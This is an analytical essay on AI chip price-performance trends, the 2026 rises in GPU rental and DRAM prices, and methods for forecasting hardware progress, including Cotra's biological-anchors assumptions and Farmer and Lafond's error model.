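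With the 8-bit figure, the gain per dollar is 21-fold (41 percent a year) instead of 37-fold. The same correction matters for the recent series because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending by the end of 2025. Rating it by its 8-bit speed would lower growth between 2023 and 2025 from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The higher rate applies to buyers who can run models on 4-bit numbers.

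Counted simply as operations per second, the B300 is 737 times as fast as the P100. Epoch AI lists the B300's ordinary FP32 speed as 80 trillion operations a second. If the P100's was half its 16-bit speed, as is usual, the gain divides as follows:

| Source of the gain, 2016–25 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More and faster ordinary circuits | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Tensor cores | 14 | 3.8 |
| Numbers of 4 bits instead of 16 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
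| All three | 737 | 9.5 |
| Rise in price | 5.5 | −2.5 |

The table has no separate row for smaller transistors because they contributed to the first two rows. Chips could not have fit so many tensor cores without them. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* likewise credits both higher transistor counts and designs made for AI. The table also shows how fully Nvidia devoted its new transistors to AI. Over nine years, ordinary FP32 speed rose 8.4-fold while the price rose 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought only about 1.5 times as much FP32 speed.

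Shorter numbers are the easiest source of gains to rule out as lasting. Going from 4 bits to 1 allows only two more halvings, so if speed doubled each time, the total remaining gain would be fourfold. At the pace implied by the two trends of Zheng and colleagues, that gain would run out in about eight years. In practice it would probably run out sooner, because accuracy falls as the numbers get shorter and converting models to very short formats takes extra work. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further reductions implausible.

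The main gain from tensor cores has already happened, and performance per dollar has since grown more slowly. Epoch AI rates the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, at 0.64 on the scale where the H100 is 1. Allowing for inflation since the A100's release, performance per dollar rose about ninefold in the four years from the P100 to the A100 (roughly 74 percent a year) and about fourfold in the five years from the A100 to the GB300 (roughly 32 percent a year). According to Zheng and colleagues, the energy needed for a trillion FP16 operations fell 11-fold from the P100 to the A100, but only threefold from the A100 to the B200.

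Tensor cores kept improving after 2017, with later versions handling larger grids of numbers. But the slower rate since 2020 is a better guide to what Nvidia achieves once its chips already consist largely of these circuits. That rate also matches the 28 percent growth in FP16 speed per dollar between the V100 and the B200.

Larger chips raise speed per GPU more than speed per dollar. Nvidia's chips had reached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so each Blackwell GPU joins two pieces of silicon. The buyer pays for twice the silicon, so speed per dollar improves only through side effects, such as smaller pieces being less likely to have defects. Nvidia can add more pieces in future generations, but buyers will pay for that silicon too.

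The remaining sources of improvement, smaller transistors and better circuit design, can continue, though manufacturing costs per transistor have been falling more slowly than they once did. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they report will continue, because so many of the gains came from measures with diminishing returns.

### Estimated prices and theoretical speeds

Few AI chips have a public price, and large buyers negotiate in private. Del Sozzo and colleagues left a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar figures because they could find no launch price. For most Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, Epoch AI estimates a single price from reported deals and executives' statements and uses it for the chip's whole life. If the GB300 cost 20 percent more than assumed, average performance per dollar for the last quarter of 2025 would be about 10 percent lower. The series does not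 reflect discounts or shortages after launch, though these can affect the rental prices that many AI developers pay instead of buying chips.

Definitions of price also vary. In an earlier series, Epoch AI calculated the price of a GPU as one-eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, including networking and other parts, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. The newer series counts only the chip and its module, and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. Our World in Data also uses consumer prices but measures speed in FP32, so its chart leaves out most of the gain from tensor cores.

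Neither Google nor Amazon sold its chips to outsiders during these years, so Epoch AI uses what each company paid its manufacturing partners as the price. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, compared with 2.33 for the GB300, whose price includes Nvidia's profit. Some of the TPU's apparent advantage therefore comes from leaving out Google's profit margin, since an outside customer would probably have to pay Google more than cost. The figures also exclude the two companies' mark-up on rented chips.

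This has had little effect on growth so far, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. It could matter more later, since moving a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would raise the average by 15 percent without any chip having improved. That would be a real saving for Google, which pays the lower price, but it would happen only once.

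All these series use theoretical peak speed. Manufacturers calculate it at a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats, and they assume that every circuit always has data to work on. Peak FP16 speed has grown 32.5 percent a year faster than memory bandwidth, so the gap between peak and real speed has probably widened for programs that need a lot of data.

Real performance can also grow faster than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of peak speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Better software may explain part of this gain, and it would have made existing chips more productive as well as new ones.

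## Rental and memory prices in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and rental prices rose in 2026. Memory prices roughly quadrupled in a year. Both increased while manufacturers were still releasing better chips.

### Why rents usually fall

Suppose a new chip does twice as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $4. Customers who can get either will pay at most $2 for the old chip. If an even newer chip doubles the work again at the same rent, the oldest chip will rent for at most $1, even though it still works as well as before. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* notes that computing tends to lose value as new chips come out, so companies that rent out GPUs want protection against falling prices.

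This reasoning assumes that anyone willing to pay $4 an hour can get a new chip. If there are too few, customers bid against one another, and the rent rises to what the work is worth to them. If that is $8 an hour, an old chip that is half as good can earn $4. The new chip's purchase price may not have changed, in which case its owner keeps the extra rent. For an H100 that cost $26,000 and is busy around the clock, an extra dollar an hour brings in $8,760 a year, a third of the purchase price. Performance per dollar of new chips can therefore improve in a year when renters get less computing for their money.

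### The rise in rents

Silicon Data compiles an hourly rental index from around 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. AI CERTs reports that Silicon Data's H100 index averaged $2.36 in June 2025, down from $3.06 some months earlier. According to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?*, H100 rent rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to close to $3 by August, roughly undoing the earlier fall. Rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

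Prices moved more sharply on the index of Ornn, a start-up that arranges short-term rentals. Tunguz (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. In May, Semafor reported that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63 percent in a month. An unsigned guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, reports that the H100 price peaked at about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63 by late May. Silicon Data's index had risen steadily to $2.64 by then.

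In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose crypto fund had invested in Ornn, published Ornn's figures for the year. Asianet Newsable and another Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, report different increases since January:

| Chip | Asianet Newsable | Russian article |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
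| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | up, no figure | 9% |

In Asianet Newsable, 9 and 143 percent are the smallest and largest gaps between actual rents and a line that falls steadily to zero over a chip's six-year life. The Russian article may have mistaken these gaps for increases since January. That would explain the H100 figure, because a line starting at January's price would have fallen about 13 percent by mid-October, and a rent 35 percent above January's would be 55 percent above the line. It doesn't explain the H200 figure, because a 160 percent increase would put the rent about 200 percent above the line.

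How much the B200's rent rose also depends on the index. On Ornn's index, the rent fell in the first quarter to about 23 percent below its January level. If the $2.31 of early March was the low point, the January rent was about $3, compared with nearly $5 on Silicon Data's index. Much of the difference between Ornn's doubling and Silicon Data's rise of 10 to 20 percent therefore comes from where each index started.

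### Completed rentals and advertised rates

A 35 percent increase in the H100's rental price looks more likely than a 54 percent increase. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites an index of completed rentals that was at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 37 percent above $2. The index had risen 4.6 percent in 30 days but fallen 1.8 percent in the last week. The median of 36 advertised rates for the same chip was $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the index.

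EconoTimes warns that the index of completed rentals and the median advertised rate are not directly comparable. The index gives more weight to larger deals, and large customers can usually negotiate discounts. The median counts a small provider's listing as much as a big one's. Advertised on-demand rates also include a premium for letting customers leave at any time, and a provider with no chips available can advertise any price. Economists faced a similar problem with Intel's list prices.

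SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that rejects implausibly large price moves and temporarily reuses a source's last price when a new one is missing. These rules keep out errors, but they could also delay the index's response to a real jump in prices.

The shortage is so severe that rental prices understate how hard computing is to get. Indexes of completed rentals leave out customers who found nothing to rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes one such customer in China, who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server in early September, well above the going rate of about 82,500.

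### Memory prices

The memory shortage affects both AI chips and the servers around them. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM, while general-purpose processors use conventional DRAM.

DRAM makers' revenue rose 365 percent in a year, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Counterpoint Research, a competing research firm, estimates the increase at 369 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

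It is less clear how much of the increase came from higher prices. *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* reports that shipments grew about 4 percent over the same year, which would mean that prices rose to 4.69 / 1.04, or 4.5 times their earlier level. But IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* gives the 4 percent as growth since the previous quarter. In March, Counterpoint forecast that the output of five big manufacturers would grow 26 percent in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Terrible news, everyone*. If yearly shipments grew that much, prices rose to only 3.7 times their earlier level. It is safer to estimate that prices roughly quadrupled.

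Prices for some conventional memory rose more. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, a factor of 5.5. High-bandwidth memory prices rose less, which held down the average.

The steepest increases came early in the year. The table combines revenue with TrendForce's figures for contract prices, including those in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

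| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change in contract prices since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | $41 billion | – |
| 2025, fourth | $54 billion | 45–55% (forecast) |
| 2026, first | $97 billion | 93–98% |
| 2026, second | $155 billion | 58–63% (forecast) |
| 2026, third | $193 billion | about 20% (from revenue and shipments) |
| 2026, fourth | – | 10–15% (forecast) |

Prices were still rising at the end of the year, but more slowly. TrendForce says the increases slowed because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and because PC and phone makers can hardly absorb more.

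### Why AI takes so much memory

AI companies were moving from training models to running them for large numbers of users, which takes more general-purpose servers. AI agents in particular need general-purpose processors as well as GPUs. Counterpoint estimates that data centres went from four GPUs per general-purpose processor to two. In Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system, each general-purpose processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. With DRAM at four times the price, the memory for each processor costs nearly 12 times as much, or about $23,000 at the average price of $1.90 a gigabit.

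Manufacturers make memory for servers, laptops and phones in the same factories, so they can shift production to whoever pays most. Cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure their supply, and other buyers had to accept them too. Supply could not grow quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and suppliers had little stock left.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It forecasts that their total capital spending will grow 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on processors, buildings and everything else except memory would fall from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

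That forecast could be far off. Kundu's *The memory boom is back* reports that an earlier TrendForce forecast put 2026 revenue from all kinds of memory at $551.6 billion. DRAM alone brought in $444 billion in the first nine months of the year.

The shortage also affected PC buyers. HP said in February that memory made up 35 percent of the cost of a PC's materials, up from 18 percent the previous quarter, according to Semafor's *RAM chip demand driving up PC costs, HP says* (2026). If the prices of the other parts didn't change, the total cost of materials rose about 26 percent in one quarter.

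Purchase-price series for AI chips miss part of this increase. Epoch AI's recent series covers only the chip and its module, not the server's separate memory. But high-bandwidth memory affects the chip's cost, and Counterpoint expects the newest kind to approach $4 a gigabit. At $4 a gigabit, a chip with 192 gigabytes, the capacity of the B200, would contain about $6,100 of memory.

### How long the shortage may last

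Samsung's finance chief expected the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). Counterpoint also expects tight supply, because the main new factories will not start production until 2028. For flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* says most new capacity will arrive in 2029 or later. Memory makers' forecasts deserve some caution, because the companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. However, the construction schedules support the forecasts.

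Forecasters agree less about the next few months. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if Han's sources meant the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

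### The boom of 2017–2019

According to Kundu, the last memory boom of comparable scale ran from 2017 to 2019 and also resulted from expanding cloud data centres. Server memory peaked at about $1 a gigabit in 2018, according to Counterpoint. Prices later fell to between 20 and 30 cents, a drop of 70 to 80 percent. The average of $1.90 in late 2026 is nearly double the 2018 peak, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the 2026 average includes high-bandwidth memory.

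Memory prices rose from 2016 to 2018 and later fell, so anyone looking only at those two years would have wrongly concluded that progress in memory had reversed. But memory prices can depart from their usual trend for much longer than two years. In Flamm's index, DRAM prices fell unusually slowly for a decade after 1985 before returning to their earlier pace.

### Level jump, cycle or rate change

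The rise in memory prices could be a level jump, a rate change, or a cycle after which prices return to their old trend. The hypothetical example below starts at $0.45 a gigabit in 2025 and assumes that prices had been falling by 20 percent a year. In all three cases, the shortage keeps the price at $1.90 from 2026 to 2028. In the rate-change case, prices then fall by 5 percent a year.

| Year | Cycle | Level jump | Rate change |
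|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| 2026 | $1.90 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| 2028 | $1.90 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $1.22 | $1.71 |
| 2032 | $0.09 | $0.78 | $1.55 |

If the producers are right about 2028, prices alone will reveal little before the end of the decade about whether this is a cycle or a lasting change in the rate. Production costs and profits can show this sooner, and so far they suggest a cycle. Global Times' *CXMT's nine-month revenue surges over 700%* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production with a process that yields at least 50 percent more chips per wafer. If a wafer costs the same to process, each chip costs at least a third less to make. CXMT's net profit was 49 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its prices could fall by almost half before it made a loss. If the rate had changed lastingly, costs per gigabit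 would stop falling and profits would return to normal while prices stayed high.

The main argument against a quick return to the old trend is that the market may have changed. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that long-term contracts may dampen the market's usual swings and that profit margins may settle above their past averages. Permanently higher margins would raise prices once, but prices could still fall at the old rate afterwards.

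Rental prices are harder to interpret. A five-year H100 lease in eastern China was offered in October at 84,000 yuan per server a month, compared with 87,000 for a one-year lease elsewhere in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If both sides expected rents to fall by a third each year, a five-year lease should cost about half as much per month as a one-year lease. The 3 percent discount implies an expected fall of less than 2 percent a year. But nobody had yet signed at that price, and US export rules limit China's supply of the newer chips that would normally push down H100 rents.

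Futures contracts would give better evidence of what traders expect, because they fix a price today for computing delivered later. The exchange operators CME and ICE both plan to offer them, based on Silicon Data's and Ornn's indexes. CME had aimed to start on October 5, but regulators had not approved either exchange's contracts when Newcomer reported in November.

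## What past rate changes imply for AI hardware forecasts

AI forecasts often look ten years ahead or more, and over that period the assumed growth rate makes a large difference. The table compares ten-year gains at AI Impacts' estimated GPU doubling time of 4.4 years, as listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, at three rates that Epoch AI measured itself, and at the rates of Nordhaus's slowest and fastest post-war decades.

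| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought in 2023–25 | 1.7 years | 59-fold |
| GPUs that researchers used for AI, to 2021 | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| All GPUs, 2006–21 | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| AI Impacts' GPU estimate | 4.4 years | 5-fold |
| Nordhaus, 1975–85 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| Nordhaus, 1985–95 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |

At the fastest of the GPU and AI chip rates, $1 billion in ten years would buy as much computing as $59 billion buys now. At the slowest, it would buy as much as $5 billion does now.

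### How far forecasts usually miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong such extrapolations tend to be. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from memory chips to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They then made thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with the actual costs.

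Their model is a random walk with drift:

- *y* next year = *y* this year + *μ* + *n*

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change) and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it forward from the latest cost. Shocks never fade in this model, so a shock that makes a product 20 percent more expensive also raises every later forecast by 20 percent. With an ordinary trend line, the forecaster instead assumes that costs will return to the line.

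Errors grow with the number of years ahead, *τ*, because shocks accumulate and because any error in the estimated drift repeats every year:

- expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, accumulated shocks add 10 to the bracket and uncertainty about the drift adds 20. With 37 yearly changes, uncertainty about the drift adds only 2.7.

In the main back-test, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. The model fitted well once they assumed that 63 percent of each year's shock recurs the following year. They chose that percentage to match the errors, so the good fit is weaker evidence for the model than if they had measured the figure independently. The carry-over estimated from the separate records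 is only about 25 percent, which is too low to explain the errors.

Forecast errors kept shrinking as the records used to make the forecasts grew longer, up to 16 yearly changes. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer records. At horizons of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

### An interval for transistors and one for AI chips

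With a carry-over of *θ*, the formula becomes

- expected squared error = *K*² × {[1 + 2*θ*(*m* − 1)/*m* + *θ*²] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) − 2*θ*} / (1 + *θ*²)

Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of transistor costs give 37 yearly changes in the natural log of cost, with a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24. At that drift, cost is forecast to fall by a factor of *e*⁵, or 148, over ten years. With *θ* at 0.63, the expected squared error in log cost is 0.0576 × (2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26) / 1.40 = 1.32, so the standard error is 1.15. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or a factor of 9.5, either way.

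| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | 95 percent interval | Fall if the drift halves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.8 to 53 | 3.5-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 16 to 1,400 | 12-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630 to 770,000 | 148-fold |

Even with almost four decades of data, the ten-year interval includes doubling times from 1.0 to 2.5 years.

AI chips have a shorter record of 18 years, over which Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year. At that rate, it would grow 31-fold over the next ten years. They did not estimate *K*, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate. That puts *K* at 0.28 for AI chips. The 80 percent interval for the ten-year gain is then 4-fold to 220-fold, which includes all four GPU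 and AI chip estimates in the first table. So even if everyone agreed on the past doubling time, the remaining uncertainty about the future would be larger than much of the current disagreement.

Adding production data may not narrow the range of forecasts much. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so a boom in chip sales should bring faster progress. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time alone, and found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

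### When the rate itself changes

The drift in the model is constant. The last column of the transistor table shows what happens if the drift instead halves on the day of the forecast. For about five years, costs stay within the 95 percent interval, so a forecaster would have little reason to suspect a change. They are outside it after ten years and far outside after twenty, because a wrong drift adds the same error every year, while random shocks partly cancel each other.

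Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their 53 technologies had breaks in trend. Their model does not represent these breaks, but they fitted the carry-over of 63 percent to a record that includes the resulting errors. The intervals therefore allow for breaks as common and as large as those in the sample, though they cannot be used to predict a particular break.

Accumulated shocks could also explain most of the variation between decades in Nordhaus's post-war rates, without any lasting change in the underlying rate. The six rates average 47 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. For a technology improving at that average rate, the relation between speed and fluctuation gives a *K* of 0.38. With constant drift, shocks of that size would give ten-year growth rates a standard deviation of about 16 points. Nordhaus's significance tests do not rule out this explanation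 if, like an ordinary regression, they treat each machine's deviation from the trend as independent. The explanation does not work for the break of the 1940s, because a technology that improved by 3 percent a year would have a *K* of only about 0.04, far too small to produce the growth that followed.

A forecaster who attributes the fast decade after 1985 to luck should treat it as a one-time jump in the level of price-performance and forecast growth at the long-run rate.

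Memory prices in 2026 are a harder test of the model. For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.45 and a *K* of 0.38. A fourfold price rise in one year is +1.39 on the logarithmic scale, which is 1.84 above the forecast, or nearly five standard errors. That should almost never happen if shocks are normally distributed, and Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such extreme shocks in their data. The model would also build the whole increase into all later forecasts, although memory prices fell by 70 to 80 percent after the 2018 boom.

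### Cotra's 2020 forecast and its record

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report that became known as "biological anchors." It estimated when someone could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with a profound effect on the world economy. Cotra needed a price of computing for every year until 2100, so she assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains.

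Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra on how she chose between old and recent trends. Price-performance had grown more slowly from 2008 to 2018, and she thought this period was probably more informative than older data. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't think it made sense to extend the slow decade over a period several times its length. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years. She called her hardware price estimates the ones in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken."

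Cotra also estimated the gains from separate causes over about 20 years:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for AI, including shorter number formats | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2 |
| All five | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than her main assumption. Spreading costs over more years helps only if progress slows, because chip designs and machines then stay in use longer. When buyers keep machines longer, each calculation becomes cheaper, but a dollar of hardware does not buy more speed.

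Her rate has held up well so far, provided the 2025 GB300 is rated on its fast 4-bit circuits. On that basis, performance per dollar rose about fourfold from the 2020 A100 to the GB300, or 32 percent a year, doubling every 2.5 years. With the GB300 rated at 8 bits, the gain is about 2.6-fold, a doubling every 3.6 years.

Cotra's starting level was much further off. In 2022 she noted that the A100 offered two to three times as much computing per dollar as her reference chip, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and that developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. These corrections raise the computing a dollar buys by a factor of 6 to 14. That equals six to nine years of progress at her assumed growth rate, so in a forecast of the next decade, a wrong starting price can matter as much as a wrong rate.

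In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also made forecasts, which implied that price-performance would double every 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050. Over 25 years that gives a 68-fold gain, compared with about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate. They also had trouble with the starting level. In one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty data, and many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. By 2023, their price forecast for 2024 was too high, and Epoch AI's estimate of the current price fell outside their 90 percent interval. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' question concerned retail prices and left out gains specific to AI, so their growth forecast is not directly comparable with Cotra's.

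When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from slower forecast growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, in price-performance.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods that lets the same hardware produce a better model. She expected about 30 percent a year, while Crox's figure, taken from Epoch AI, was 200 percent. A forecast can therefore be about right on hardware and still be decades off on AI. The essay also repeats Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single fixed halving time for computing prices.

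*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued early on that it was too optimistic to assume hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years over 50 years. Five years of data cannot settle a disagreement about a 50-year rate, especially when the measured doubling time of price-performance depends on whether 4-bit arithmetic counts.

### Forecasts from physical limits

A forecaster can estimate where a trend must stop instead of extending it. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It combines this limit with a model of how a GPU's speed depends on its features, and forecasts that speed will plateau between 2027 and 2035 at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP32.

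Nvidia's B300 of 2025 reaches 80 trillion, just below that range. FP32 speed has grown about 27 percent a year since the P100 of 2016. At that pace it would pass 100 trillion in 2026 and 1,000 trillion around 2036, so the forecast is still plausible. But it is less relevant to AI than it once seemed, because manufacturers now devote much of each chip to tensor cores.

*Predicting GPU performance* forecasts speed, not price. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the researchers explained that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found price changes too hard to estimate. Price-performance could keep rising for some years after speed levels off, since prices could still fall.

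Other models use energy limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current technology, drawing on an Epoch AI estimate of a 200-fold gain in calculations per joule. Near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, the total gain would be about a millionfold. Zheng and colleagues report that the energy needed for an FP16 operation fell threefold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 19 years. The forecast is too recent to judge, but it gives little reason to expect energy limits to stop progress within the next decade.

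*Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, finds that training runs beyond about 10³⁵ operations would probably need a radically different kind of computing. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and Epoch AI reports that training runs have since grown about 10,000-fold. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, they would reach 10³⁵ in a little over 11 years. But training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, so a run of that size would cost more than a million times as much as today's, and developers would run out of money long before they reached it.

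### Long averages, recent rates and causes

Nordhaus's decade-by-decade data allow a small test of whether it is better to extrapolate the long-run average or the most recent rate. The table shows how far each method's forecast would have been from the actual ten-year gain.

| Decade forecast | Error from the previous decade's rate | Error from the average since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–75 | 1.9 times too high | 2.1 times too high |
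| 1975–85 | 4.3 times too high | 7.2 times too high |
| 1985–95 | 190 times too low | 44 times too low |
| From 1995 | 3.9 times too high | 5.4 times too low |

The recent rate was closer in three of the four decades, but its error in 1985 was by far the largest. The test makes both methods look better than they would have in practice, because Nordhaus estimated the rates with hindsight. Four decades are too few to show which method is better, and a forecaster using either one would have had no warning of the acceleration after 1985.

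In Farmer and Lafond's back-tests, forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, but the main comparison used no more than 16 yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond also suggest that constant growth may be a reasonable approximation for computers only over 50 years or less, because longer series look superexponential. Data on clerks and adding machines would therefore add little to a forecast for AI chips, and the long-run average for GPUs since about 2007 is more relevant.

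Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year for 2023–25 is a weak basis on its own for a ten-year forecast. Even with three yearly changes, slightly more than the series covers, the formula would give 33 for the uncertain drift and 10 for future shocks. The forecaster would also have to estimate *K* from those three changes, which makes the expected squared error infinite.

Studying the causes of a trend can help forecasters predict a slowdown before it appears in the data. Moore did this in 1975 when he predicted that growth in component counts would slow, although he got the date wrong.

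For AI chips, the sources of growth that could continue are better transistors and circuit designs. After tensor cores arrived, performance per dollar rose 21 percent a year from the A100 to the GB300, both rated at 8 bits, and 28 percent a year from the V100 to the B200 at 16 bits. Over ten years, these rates give a 7-fold to 12-fold gain. Even shorter number formats could bring a one-time gain of another factor of four at most. If every buyer paid as little above manufacturing cost as Google does for its TPUs, that might bring another one-time gain of a factor of 2.5, judging by Epoch AI's figures. With both one-time gains in full and the higher growth rate, the total would be about 120-fold.

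A range of 7 to 120 is not much narrower than the statistical interval of 4 to 220, but its high end depends on specific events that a forecaster can watch for. Without cheaper chips from new competitors or useful arithmetic below 4 bits, a gain of around 10-fold looks more likely than a 59-fold one. The method's weakness is that it leaves out causes nobody has thought of. A similar list of causes made in 1985 would probably not have added up to a 1,700-fold gain. Cotra expected new technologies such as optical computing to add something eventually, but she had much less confidence in her forecast for the years after 2040.

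### How much chips contribute to training compute

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, depends on how much a developer spends and on how much computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add up:

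- ln 5 = 1.61 for training compute
- ln 3.5 = 1.25 for spending
- ln 1.49 = 0.40 for performance per dollar

Better chip price-performance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth (0.40 / 1.61), and higher spending for the rest. The parts add up to slightly more than the total because the estimates cover different periods. Longer training runs count as spending, since a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays roughly twice as much.

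Spending was also the main driver of growth in AI compute in the 2010s. The compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. *On AI and Compute* cites Ryan Carey's finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Better chip price-performance therefore supplied only 8 to 25 percent of the growth. Carey predicted in 2018 that the rise in spending could last another 3.5 to 10 years.

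Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. But a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years if costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year. Cotra thought a company might spend $100 billion on a single run by 2040, and that spending would eventually grow only as fast as the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3 percent a year.

The supply of chips also limits growth. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of each year's new capacity will double annually. At that rate, a share of 1 percent now would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Developers can postpone this by training for longer or using older chips, but not indefinitely.

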